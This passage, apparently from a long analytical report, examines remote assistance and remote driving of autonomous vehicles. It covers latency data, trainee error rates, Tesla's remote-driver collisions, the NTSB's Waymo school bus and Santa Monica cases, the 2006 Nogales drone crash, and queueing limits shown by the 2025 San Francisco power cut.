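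The failed runs looked like the swings in the worked example. The lane-keeper reacted to an outdated view of the lane, overshot and then corrected too far the other way, and this began on curves. But even without added delay, the lane-keeper was mediocre and spent about 5% of the time more than 2.3 metres off the reference path. Its failure at a round-trip delay of 220 milliseconds is therefore a poor estimate of where a person would fail. The Munich drivers managed with more than twice that delay.

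Experiments also tend to hold the delay constant, as Khalil and Kwon did, but on mobile networks it varies. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite a test in an American city in which latency over a 4G network averaged 82 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 30. They also cite American measurements as high as 358 milliseconds. A driver can learn to allow for a steady delay, but a sudden increase makes a familiar correction too strong, and the driver has no warning until the car fails to respond.

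### The latencies companies report

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked the seven companies in its 2026 investigation for their average and worst latencies. All figures in the table are one-way, and a dash means the published report gives no figure.

| Company | Average, one-way | Worst case, one-way |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, assistants in the United States | 150 ms | – |
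| Waymo, assistants overseas | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the vehicle, 80 ms to it | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora | None given | None given |
| Tesla | None given | None given |

The senator's report cites Neumeier and colleagues for the claim that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. Most of the averages look well below that, but a remote driver would experience the delay in both directions. Doubling a one-way figure only roughly estimates the round trip, because video usually takes longer to encode and send than a command does. Motional's two figures add up to 380 milliseconds, but doubling the slower one would give 600.

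For six of the seven companies, none of this can start the swing described above, because their remote assistants don't steer. The vehicle's own software corrects the car's position without waiting for the network. Assistants still see the scene late, and a car at 30 mph travels 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds. But that delay is small compared with the several seconds people need to understand a scene on a monitor, so Waymo's extra tenth of a second to the Philippines is probably a comparatively minor risk.

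Latency matters most for Tesla, the exception, but the company gave the senator no latency figure. Nobody outside Tesla can therefore calculate how firmly its remote drivers could correct before the car became unstable.

### The first 200 kilometres

Most evidence from real streets comes from Vay, a German company whose remote drivers deliver hire cars to customers. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) followed 25 Vay trainees in Las Vegas. Hans works for Vay. The trainees drove 14,292 km (8,881 miles) in daylight and dry weather, on streets with limits of up to 35 mph, with a safety driver in the car.

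The safety drivers stepped in 183 times, or about once every 78 km, because of something the remote driver did or failed to do. Most interventions were for fairly minor problems, such as making other drivers slow down without an emergency. The researchers thought damage to the car had been likely in only two cases. The count depends on the safety drivers' judgement, although Hans and Adamy included only interventions they considered appropriate.

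Interventions were most frequent during a trainee's first 200 km. The rate fell steeply until about 400 km and then levelled off. If some of the weakest trainees dropped out early, part of the improvement may be due to their leaving rather than to learning.

Hans and Adamy's *Learning from Disengagements* (2025) examines the reasons for the same 183 interventions. In 35 of them, the remote driver braked too late for a sign or traffic light. Trainees with less than 200 km of experience accounted for 27 of the 35, though they drove 29% of the total distance. Per kilometre, they made this mistake about eight times as often as trainees with more experience.

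In 25 of the 27 cases, the trainee noticed the stop sign or traffic light and named it aloud, but didn't brake enough. These trainees understood the scene and chose the right action, then carried it out badly. A remote driver in an emergency can also decide correctly and then misapply the pedal, and faster recognition wouldn't prevent that error.

Some remote drivers made the opposite mistake and braked too hard. In a separate dataset covering 20 drivers and 2,644 km, Hans and Adamy counted 558 episodes of harsh braking, or one every 4.7 km. They classed some of these as stronger than the situation required and described the drivers as overcompensating. Two-thirds of these excessive stops came before junctions with signs or traffic lights.

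The study counts any braking stronger than 2.5 metres per second squared as "harsh", which is a fairly mild standard. A driver making an emergency stop would brake more than twice as hard. The study also has no figures for the same people driving ordinary cars, so it can't show how many of these episodes were due to driving remotely.

Steering produced fewer harsh episodes, 142 in all. In 36 of them, the driver took a bend at 12 mph or more and then had to correct the steering. These 36 are the closest examples in the data to over-correction on a real road, but a single correction in a bend is very different from swings that grow with each correction.

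Late braking and excessive braking could both come from delay. A driver who sees the car's position late may brake late, and one who doesn't yet see the car respond may press too hard. Both errors could equally come from the trainees being unable to feel the car slow down and having to judge its deceleration from the screen, which is the explanation Hans and Adamy emphasise. Of 19 remote drivers who answered a questionnaire, 11 found braking challenging, and one described difficulty in "figuring out the braking pressure when coming to a stop". Separating the two causes would require an experiment that varied the delay while keeping the physical sensations the same.

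Experienced remote drivers seem to compensate for the delay by acting earlier. One who had driven more than 1,000 km remotely reported releasing the accelerator a few metres before braking seemed necessary. This works for a traffic light visible from a distance, but not for an unexpected hazard.

Vay's trainees gained their experience by driving continuously. A remote driver who only rescues stuck robotaxis may move each car 100 metres, and would then need 2,000 rescues to cover 200 km. Unless the operator provides extensive practice, such a driver could spend a long time in the least reliable part of the learning curve.

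### Tesla's five collisions

Tesla has reported five collisions in which a remote driver was in control. The last column of the table shows how far the car would have moved during a round-trip delay of 0.4 seconds. This figure is an assumption because Tesla hasn't disclosed its actual delay.

| Date and place | What happened | Speed | Distance in 0.4 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The car would not move forward. The remote driver turned left over a kerb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph | 1.4 m |
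| January 2026, Austin | The remote driver went straight ahead after a request for help with navigation and hit a construction barricade | 9 mph | 1.6 m |
| May 2026, Houston | The remote driver was recovering the car from a dead-end road and hit a hidden tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph | 0.36 m |
| August 2026, Dallas | The remote driver moved forward between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV and touched the SUV | 0.4 mph | 0.07 m |
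| August 2026, Austin | The remote driver was going through an alley between a utility pole and a dumpster and hit the dumpster | About 1 mph | 0.18 m |

In its account of the January crash, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043* (2026), Tesla states that the car had stopped before the remote driver took over. The barricade scraped its front left wing and tyre. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* describes the May crash, in which the remote driver kept trying to recover the car after it had entered the slope. Lambert's *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its 'Robotaxis,' data shows* (2026) describes the two August crashes. Neither car had passengers, and Tesla reported only property damage.

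Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 43 robotaxi crashes in federal data through September 2026, and the number with a remote driver was still five. In two of those five reports, only the written description shows that a remote driver was in control, so a search of the field meant to record this would have missed them.

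A swing caused by latency can't plausibly explain the Dallas collision, because at 0.4 mph the car would have moved only 7 centimetres during the assumed delay. The remote driver more likely misjudged the gap beside the SUV, which is easy to do on a flat picture from fixed cameras. The collisions with the dumpster and the tree stump also suggest trouble with seeing or judging clearance. Delay could have contributed more to the fence and barricade collisions, where the car would have travelled about a metre and a half before any correction took effect, but neither description mentions repeated steering.

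The descriptions contain no sign of panic either. Like the first two collisions, the later three happened during routine work, and nobody was in immediate danger when the remote driver took over. All five show that remote driving can be difficult even at very low speed.

Tesla's crash reports can't show how often remote takeovers fail, because a takeover that went well would not produce a report. Lambert's observation that every remote takeover in those reports ended in a collision, which Loynds (2026) repeats in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, is therefore true but uninformative. Waymo and Zoox don't use remote driving on the road, so their more than 2,700 crash reports since 2021 never describe a remote driver in control. Motorhead contrasts those reports with Tesla's, but the difference reflects the companies' choice of method rather than the skill of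 their staff.

A useful record would include every takeover, the distance driven, the latency at the time and the driver's wheel and pedal movements, but Tesla has published none of this data. An investigator could use it to tell whether a driver misjudged a gap or was struggling with the delay in the car's response.

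## Giving wrong instructions from a mistaken picture

Remote assistants can send a vehicle into danger by giving it wrong information, even when they are calm and have time to look. They don't steer, so a delayed link can't make them swerve, but they may misunderstand the scene on the screen and give an answer that would be correct if the scene were as they imagined it.

A remote assistant is more likely to give a wrong instruction when the vehicle sends a narrow question, because the assistant may check only the detail in question and ignore everything else. The cameras show only part of the street, and what they show can mislead. For instance, when several cars drive past a stopped bus, the bus looks less like a reason to stop. People who control a vehicle directly can also be wrong about what a lever or other control does.

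### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and two stop arms (folding stop signs) stuck out from the driver's side. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals and stay stopped.

An empty Waymo car was coming the other way. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed what happened next, partly from video, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

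The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car then passed the bus, this time in the lane to the right of the Waymo car. After that, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

The NTSB published this preliminary account on 3 March 2026. In September, its page still gave no probable cause, and no final report appears to have followed by early December. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the investigation to take 12 to 24 months, so the final report may not come out until 2027 or early 2028.

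The NTSB established that the agent's answer was wrong and that the car moved off after receiving it. It had not explained why the agent said "No", or ruled out that the car would have moved anyway, when School Bus Fleet published *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). That headline goes further than the investigators did by implying that they had settled the cause. The timing makes the agent's answer the most likely trigger, but confirming this would require the car's logs.

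### Possible reasons for the answer

One possible reason is the wording of the prompt, which combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. "No" would have been correct if either part was false, so an agent who misjudged one part would have got the whole answer wrong. The prompt also gave no warning that the car might drive on after a "No". The NTSB has not published the agent's screen, so it's unclear whether the agent could have answered "not sure".

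Other traffic may have misled the agent. Four cars had passed the bus before the agent answered, which could suggest to someone who had just joined the scene that the bus wasn't loading. Three of them also drove between the bus and the Waymo car, so they may have briefly blocked the view. But the NTSB has not established which of these cars the agent saw.

Poor image quality may also explain the mistake. The bus was on the far side of a five-lane road, with two lanes between it and the Waymo car. Flashing lights are dark part of the time, so a still picture or jerky video could make them look switched off. The stop arms do not flash, but they might be hard to see in a small or blurred picture. The weather that morning was clear and dry, so it was not the cause.

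The agent may also have felt rushed. Waymo measures its agents by correctness and handling time, according to the company's letter to Senator Markey. An agent who wants a good time score has a reason not to take a second look. But Waymo also immediately decertifies agents who make mistakes and retrains them before they return to live work, which gives them a strong reason to be careful. The car was empty and stationary, so no passenger was in danger while the agent looked.

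The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. The licence concern applies mainly to Waymo's staff in the Philippines, and this agent was in Michigan. Ordinary latency is also an unlikely cause, because the bus was already showing its signals when the car stopped, and a picture from a fraction of a second earlier would have shown them too. A frozen picture could have misled the agent, but there is no public evidence of one.

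The NTSB could test several of these explanations by showing the same images and prompt to other trained agents. If many of them also answered "No", the fault would lie mainly in the picture or the question. If nearly all answered "Yes", this agent probably had a lapse. Repeating the test with the passing cars edited out would show how much they influenced the answer.

### A fault in the software as well

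Waymo's cars had been passing school buses in Austin for months, and the company traced many of the earlier cases to its software. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, describes the fault. Waymo had programmed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. After a software update in August 2025, some cars that had stopped for a school bus wrongly calculated that they were blocking it and drove on.

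Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to this fault, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025. It finished updating the affected cars on 17 November, nearly two months before the January case on East Oltorf Street. In that case, the car stopped as it should have and moved off only after a person responded to its query.

Waymo vehicles kept illegally passing school buses after the update. The Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while pupils were using the buses, and Koopman writes that the company refused. The NTSB later began investigating another passing on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

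In November 2026, NHTSA began reviewing whether the recall had fixed the problem in 2,895 vehicles. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the update. The regulator has not disclosed how many of them involved a remote agent, so the wrong answer in January could have been an isolated mistake or one of several.

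### What vehicles can reject

Most of the companies had assured Senator Markey that a remote assistant's mistake would not make a vehicle do something dangerous. Interiano, for example, wrote that an Aurora truck would not accept a recommendation if it was unsafe to do so.

| Company | Assurance in its letter |
|---|---|
| Aurora | The truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do so |
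| May Mobility | The software must approve every suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it |
| Motional | The vehicle will not proceed if it detects a risk, such as an object in its path |
| Nuro | The system overrides inputs that could create a risk |
| Tesla | No promise to reject unsafe advice, but limits on speed, acceleration and when a remote driver can take control |
| Waymo | The system can reject suggestions and refuses unsafe paths |
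| Zoox | The vehicle would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a risk |

Markey's office attributed this assurance to all seven companies, although Tesla's published letter does not contain it. The office argued that the Austin case casts doubt on the assurance. Whether it does depends on the kind of advice involved.

A vehicle can check a suggested path against its own sensors. In an example from Waymo, an agent suggested a route slightly too early, and the car waited before taking it because a cyclist was about to cross. Waymo says it tests this ability before every software release, and the NTSB's account does not contradict that narrower claim.

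The agent in Austin gave the car a fact about the signals rather than a path to follow. The car had requested help because its software needed it to interpret the signals, so it was unlikely to detect that the answer was wrong. A check for obstacles might have found nothing, because the danger was that a child would cross the road later. Zoox's promise to ignore guidance that "conflicts with reality" has the same limit, since the vehicle can compare the guidance only with what its own software has detected.

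The software could still have given its own evidence some weight. Suppose it calculated an 80% chance that the signals were on, and that agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. The chance that the signals are on despite a "No" is then

(0.8 × 0.02) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) = 0.075

or about one in 13. If agents are wrong 8% of the time, roughly the error rate in Mutzenich's experiment with stationary scenes on a monitor, the chance rises to about one in four. These figures are only illustrative, because Waymo has not published how confident the car was or how it weighs an agent's answer. The calculation also assumes that agents are equally likely to err in either direction and that their mistakes are unrelated to the software's. If the same obstructed view confuses both, the risk is higher.

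The wrong "No" allowed the empty car to drive past children boarding a bus, while a wrong "Yes" would only have made it wait briefly. Even a fairly reliable "No" may therefore not have justified moving.

Waymo's recall report states that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people remained fully functional while the cars drove past buses. A car might therefore have braked if a child had stepped out. But buses have stop signals so that children don't have to rely on a driver or computer reacting in time.

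The Austin case became public largely because the bus had cameras that recorded passing vehicles. No crash occurred, so a search of crash reports would probably have missed it. The senator had also asked the companies to describe any crash or near miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional reported none, while Waymo and May Mobility withheld the information as confidential. Waymo's reply was dated 17 February, five weeks after the Austin case and two weeks before the NTSB published its account. Other wrong answers could easily have gone unreported where no camera recorded the result.

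The Waymo car that ran a red light in January 2024 also followed bad advice. A moped rider fell in that incident, and if the moped was still approaching when the car set off, a check for objects in the car's path might have missed the danger. Koopman's short description does not include what the operator saw or what the car asked, so it is unclear whether the wording of a question or a poor picture caused the mistake.

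### The drone crash near Nogales

A remote pilot who controls an aircraft directly can misunderstand the controls as well as the scene. This happened in Arizona in 2006, when US Customs and Border Protection lost a Predator B drone that was patrolling the Mexican border at night. The agency owned the drone, and the manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilot.

The ground control station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from one while a Border Patrol agent worked the drone's camera from the other. If his console failed, the pilot could transfer control to the camera console. Both consoles had the same set of levers, but the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains that one lever did quite different things depending on which console controlled the aircraft.

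| Lever position | On the console flying the drone | On the camera console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Narrows the iris |

The camera operator usually left this lever in the middle, so before a transfer the pilot had to move it forward to match the lever on his own console. Otherwise the transfer would shut off the fuel.

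The pilot began his second spell of the night at 3 a.m. on 25 April. Soon afterwards, one of his screens went blank, then came back with its data frozen. According to SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006*, which reproduces parts of the NTSB's factual report, he told the Border Patrol agent that they needed to switch positions, and the agent left the station. The pilot checked the ignition and the stability system on the camera console. He did not use the checklist or match the levers, and later said he had been in a "hurry". When he transferred control, the engine stopped.

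He noticed that the drone was losing height but did not know why. The camera console was not displaying the flight graphics, which normally include engine data. Another display showed engine warnings mixed with less urgent ones. An alarm sounded, but the system used the same tone for every fault. An avionics technician in the station heard it and thought the drone had lost its satellite connection.

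The pilot then shut down the ground equipment that linked him to the drone. If the link was lost, the drone would normally climb to 15,000 feet and follow a set course until someone restored contact. Shutting down the equipment would have been a sensible response to a frozen console, but the drone couldn't climb without engine power. It began the set course, kept descending and dropped below the line of sight that the radio link required.

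The NTSB found that the second console had been working. The pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised that it had failed. Like the Air France co-pilots, he tried to fix a fault he mistakenly believed he had. His attempted fix cut the connection he needed to restart the engine.

His former instructor arrived soon after the shutdown and saw that the levers were in the wrong positions. By then the drone was too low for him to regain contact, according to Werfelman's *Reining in the UAs* (2007). The drone crashed at about 3:50 a.m., within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt.

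### Haste, levers and supervision

The pilot's haste was an immediate cause of the crash. The checklist was at the console, and the technician could have helped him work through it, as the procedures required. He phoned his instructor during the emergency but did not ask the people beside him for help. He also failed to tell air traffic control that the drone had dropped below its reserved airspace.

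A hurried pilot is more likely to skip a step, but the design of the levers made this omission so harmful. Specialists in human error call this a mode error, in which a person uses a control correctly for one mode while the system is in another. A lever in the middle position was harmless while the console controlled the camera, but stopped the engine once the console controlled the drone's flight. The system let the pilot transfer control without first checking that the levers matched.

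In July 2004, the crew of a similar drone operated by the US Coast Guard had also cut off the fuel when switching positions. The engine stopped, but they restarted it. Because two crews made almost the same mistake within two years, one pilot's carelessness is a poor explanation by itself. The 2004 crew's recovery also shows how much the outcome depended on recognising the failure.

The pilot had to transfer control because his console had stopped working. A logbook recorded nine lock-ups in the three months before the crash, including two before take-off on the accident flight. Staff usually cleared them by switching the power off and on. Before take-off, the technician had swapped the main processor cards between the two consoles, which may have moved the fault to the backup. He had not replaced the card because the agency had bought few spare parts.

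The pilot's training was also inadequate for this aircraft. He had 519 hours on the earlier Predator A but only 27 on the Predator B, five of them in training. The Predator A has no lever like the one that shut off the fuel, so most of his drone experience had not prepared him to check it. His training records did not specify which emergency procedures he had practised.

The pilot had also not completed some of his training modules. A trainee official at the border agency had verbally approved him to fly if an instructor was in the control station, but the instructor was in another building. In May, after the crash, an Air Force representative refused to approve the pilot.

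The NTSB's *Unmanned Aircraft Crash Near Nogales International Airport* (2007) gives the pilot's skipped checklist and the instructor's absence as the probable cause, and lists the unresolved lock-ups, poor maintenance and weak oversight as contributing factors. The finding does not mention the levers, though the first of the board's 22 recommendations was to prevent accidental engine shutdowns. The finding seems to understate the design's role, since a system that blocked the transfer of control while the levers were in different positions would have stopped the sequence however hurried the pilot was.

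Someone proposed such a block after the crash, but by October 2007 the NTSB still could not confirm that it worked, because the border agency and General Atomics had not released the details. The board also asked for distinct warnings in order of urgency, a way to restart the engine after losing the direct link, better emergency training and a backup pilot or equivalent. The border agency had meanwhile reviewed its programme and tightened its procedures and oversight.

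The Nogales crash is unusually direct evidence about remote emergencies because a real pilot was handling a real failure from the ground. But it involved one type of console about twenty years ago, and today's robotaxi assistants have no fuel lever. Remote driving is a closer comparison. If a remote driver's steering wheel points straight ahead while the car's wheels are turned, the car could lurch when the driver takes over, unless the software aligns the two first.

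### After a collision

Eleven days after the Austin case, another Waymo agent in Novi handled a collision in Santa Monica, California, apparently without a mistake. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January, an empty Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph near a primary school. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a queue on the other side of the road and crossed quickly between two vehicles.

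The Waymo car braked by itself but hit the girl with its front right corner, then stopped in its lane almost at once. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb. The agent contacted the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road, where it stayed until the police arrived. The girl reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance to take her to hospital.

NHTSA (2026) initially said the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB, which has seen the video, places her between cars waiting at a junction. In both versions, she appeared too suddenly for a remote supervisor to have prevented the impact. The agent's work began after the car had stopped, when there was time to look and call for help.

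This scene was also easier to understand than the one in San Francisco in 2023, because the girl had walked away from the car. The NTSB has not published what the agent checked before moving the car, or how long that took. NHTSA is examining both the driving that led to the impact and the response afterward, according to Education Week (2026). The case shows that remote assistance can work as intended after a crash, but not how often it does.

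The Cruise car in San Francisco moved before anyone had answered its alert, so the dragging was not a supervisor's error. Koopman attributes the movement to the software misdiagnosing the crash.

Waymo's cars may also move after a crash without a person's approval. The company told Senator Markey in a letter that staff should receive a request to confirm a collision in about 100 milliseconds, but that the car pulls over "with or without this confirmation". In Santa Monica, however, the car stayed in its lane until the agent directed it to the kerb. The software may therefore treat some crashes, such as those involving pedestrians, differently, but Waymo did not explain in the letter when a car waits and when it moves.

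## When many vehicles need help at once

A remote assistance centre can manage with far fewer agents than vehicles as long as the vehicles need help at different times. A power cut, network fault or flood can leave hundreds of them needing help within minutes. If the centre is staffed for ordinary days, most of those vehicles then have to wait, however skilled the agents are.

### Watching three, five, seven or nine vehicles

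Estimates of how many vehicles one person can supervise range from two to 12. According to *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, the estimates vary largely because earlier experiments mixed watching vehicles with helping them, and some kinds of help take far longer than others. Bogg and Birrell therefore tested watching without helping, in the same Coventry sessions as the withheld alert.

The researchers measured performance, decisions, situation awareness and perceived workload. Each vehicle had a problem that needed intervention about once every ten minutes, so problems came more often as the fleet grew.

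| Vehicles watched | Average time between problems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 minutes 20 seconds | Some participants micro-managed and intervened needlessly |
| 5 | 2 minutes | Best situation awareness, and monitoring in its best range |
| 7 | 1 minute 26 seconds | Monitoring still in its best range |
| 9 | 1 minute 7 seconds | Published accounts differ |

Bogg and Birrell settled on five vehicles because situation awareness peaked there and people could still react quickly without feeling overwhelmed. Responses took 13 seconds on average, according to Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025). The university also says performance "dropped considerably" with nine vehicles, but according to the paper's abstract, people could manage nine temporarily without significant degradation. Both statements could be true if the drop was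 noticeable but not statistically significant with only 24 participants, but nine is a poor number to plan for either way.

The abstract uses "surge" to mean an increase in the number of vehicles on the screen, to nine. The experiment did not test what happens when all nine develop a problem at once, as they might in a power cut.

It also left out the work of solving the problems. If each one takes a minute to resolve, a person who both watches and helps five of these vehicles would spend half their time helping. With nine vehicles, they would spend 90% of their time helping and have almost none left to watch the other eight. The limit of five therefore applies only to watching, at this rate of problems. Real vehicles may get stuck much less often than once every ten minutes, so one person could help more of them, though staying alert would be harder.

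### One supervisor for dozens of vehicles

Plans for one person to supervise more than 30 vehicles far exceed a limit of five, as does Waymo's ratio of about 43 vehicles per agent. But Waymo's agents take requests from a queue, so the number of vehicles they can serve depends on how often each vehicle requests help and how long each request takes to answer.

Companies keep those figures secret, but *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) cites one for Cruise, whose cars in San Francisco triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles on average. If Waymo's cars needed help that often, their four million miles a week would produce an average of 80 to 160 requests a minute. Seventy agents taking a minute over each request could not keep up. Waymo's cars must therefore need help less often than Cruise's did,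 or its agents must handle requests much faster. A ratio of 43 could be comfortable on an ordinary day, but it doesn't show how much capacity is left for a day when many cars need help at once.

MIT researchers calculated how many supervisors a fleet would need if a person had to oversee risky motorway merges. MIT News' *Exploring new methods for increasing safety and reliability of autonomous vehicles* reports that one supervisor for every 47 vehicles could cover 99.9999% of merges if 30% of all cars on the road were cooperative autonomous vehicles. A cooperative vehicle already on the motorway might adjust its speed to let another one in, so nobody has to supervise the merge. Without cooperation, coverage fell below 99%.

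Hickert and colleagues then used traffic data from three California counties to simulate 1,097 merge points over one day. They counted a merge as needing supervision if the joining vehicle and one already on the motorway could both reach the merge point within a short period. The counties needed over 99% fewer supervisors than if every vehicle had one on board. Cooperation improved reliability by an average of 3.67 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 4,700.

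The 99.9999% reliability figure in this work is the chance that a supervisor is free, so it does not measure how many merges would end safely. A merge at motorway speed leaves a supervisor a few seconds to act, and Mutzenich's participants needed almost six seconds to understand a stationary scene on a monitor. MIT News itself describes remote supervision at high speed as hypothetical.

The calculation also depends on requests arriving independently. Hickert and colleagues use a standard formula from queueing theory for the share of requests that find every supervisor busy:

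*P* = (*A*ᵏ / *k*!) / (1 + *A* + *A*²/2! + … + *A*ᵏ/*k*!)

Here *k* is the number of supervisors, and *A* is the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes each one takes. Suppose 1,000 vehicles each request help about once an hour, and 25 supervisors spend a minute on each request. *A* is then 16.7, and 1.3% of requests arrive when every supervisor is busy. If something makes the vehicles request help six times as often, *A* rises to 100 and that share rises to 75%.

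Hickert and colleagues simulated a standard weekday and left unusual days to future work. They found that sharing supervisors across counties reduced the number needed, because one county may be quiet while another is busy. Sharing supervisors between cities would also help with a local power cut, but not with a software fault that affects every city at once.

### How a queue builds up

In the MIT formula, a request is lost if every supervisor is busy, because a merging car can't wait. When a robotaxi has stopped at a junction, its request can wait in a queue until a supervisor is free.

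Suppose the same 1,000 vehicles each request help once, with the requests spread evenly over ten minutes. That makes 100 requests a minute, but the 25 agents can answer only 25 a minute, so the queue grows by 75 a minute. After ten minutes, 750 vehicles are waiting. Even if no more requests arrive, the agents need another 30 minutes to clear the queue.

If agents answer requests in the order they arrive, a vehicle that requests help one minute into the surge waits three minutes, and one that requests it at the end waits 30 minutes. The average wait is 15 minutes. The next table shows how the result changes if one assumption changes.

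| Change | Vehicles waiting after 10 minutes | Further time to clear the queue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 750 | 30 minutes |
| 50 agents instead of 25 | 500 | 10 minutes |
| Each request takes 30 seconds | 500 | 10 minutes |
| Each request takes 2 minutes | 875 | 70 minutes |
| Only half the vehicles need to ask | 250 | 10 minutes |

Preventing the queue altogether would take 100 agents, who would be busy only 17% of the time on an ordinary day. Halving requests clears the queue as quickly as doubling the staff and leaves fewer vehicles stuck at the peak. The two-minute case may be the most realistic, because people take longer to understand complicated scenes and a disaster produces many of them.

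The example also assumes, optimistically, that each vehicle asks for help only once. A car that gets through one junction with its traffic lights out may stop and ask again at the next. Stationary cars can also block others, which then need help too. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith describes noticing robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in photographs of the San Francisco power cut. Freeing one may require moving another first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate request. Smith also speculates that poor sorting of requests could make delays escalate beyond what a shortage of agents would cause.

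### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes a car asked a remote agent to confirm that it could go and did not move until someone answered. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

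The timeline below combines two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, one by Waymo (2026) and one that San Francisco's transport agency wrote with the city's emergency services (SFMTA, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, 2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From noon | Some traffic lights fail, but Waymo's cars have no notable trouble for the first few hours |
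| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and agents take longer to answer |
| 5:28 p.m. | City staff call Waymo about a car blocking an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
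| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls about a car blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives more reports of problems than at any other time that day |

The car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before requests surged, so the queue doesn't explain every obstruction. The later reports show that suspending rides did not clear the streets at once, because cars already stuck at junctions still needed help.

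Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. In over 96% of these cases, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff or emergency crews had to retrieve the rest. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, counted at least 63 of these retrievals. It also says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this seems to confuse stops with cars. Waymo adds that ordinary traffic caused some of the stops, and that it can't always tell whether an agent's help was necessary.

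The 1,593 stops over 11 hours averaged about 2.4 a minute, a rate three agents could have handled if they spent a minute on each. The requests must have come in a sharp burst, taken much longer than a minute each, or far outnumbered the recorded stops. The count excludes any request that an agent answered within two minutes, and Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

Waymo has not published the number of requests, how long they waited or how many agents were working, so nobody outside the company can repeat the queue calculation with the real figures. At a March 2026 hearing about the power cut, according to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives declined to tell the city's supervisors how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic. They also declined to give the ratio of remote operators to vehicles, although the company's *Advice, not control* (2026) had given the worldwide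 figures two weeks earlier.

The city's emergency dispatchers also had to wait for Waymo. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., they made 31 calls to its hotline for first responders and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, so Waymo's staff shortage took up their time when the city needed them elsewhere.

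SFMTA identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It considers 42 an undercount because crews put emergency work before record-keeping. Waymo had also had some warning, since dispatchers made five calls to the hotline during an earlier emergency on 8 June 2025, lasting 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response.

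Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The two are hard to separate, because the cars behaved as Waymo had designed them to, and the design included a rule that made them stop and request help. That rule caused little trouble in a small fleet but much more when hundreds of cars followed it during the same blackout.

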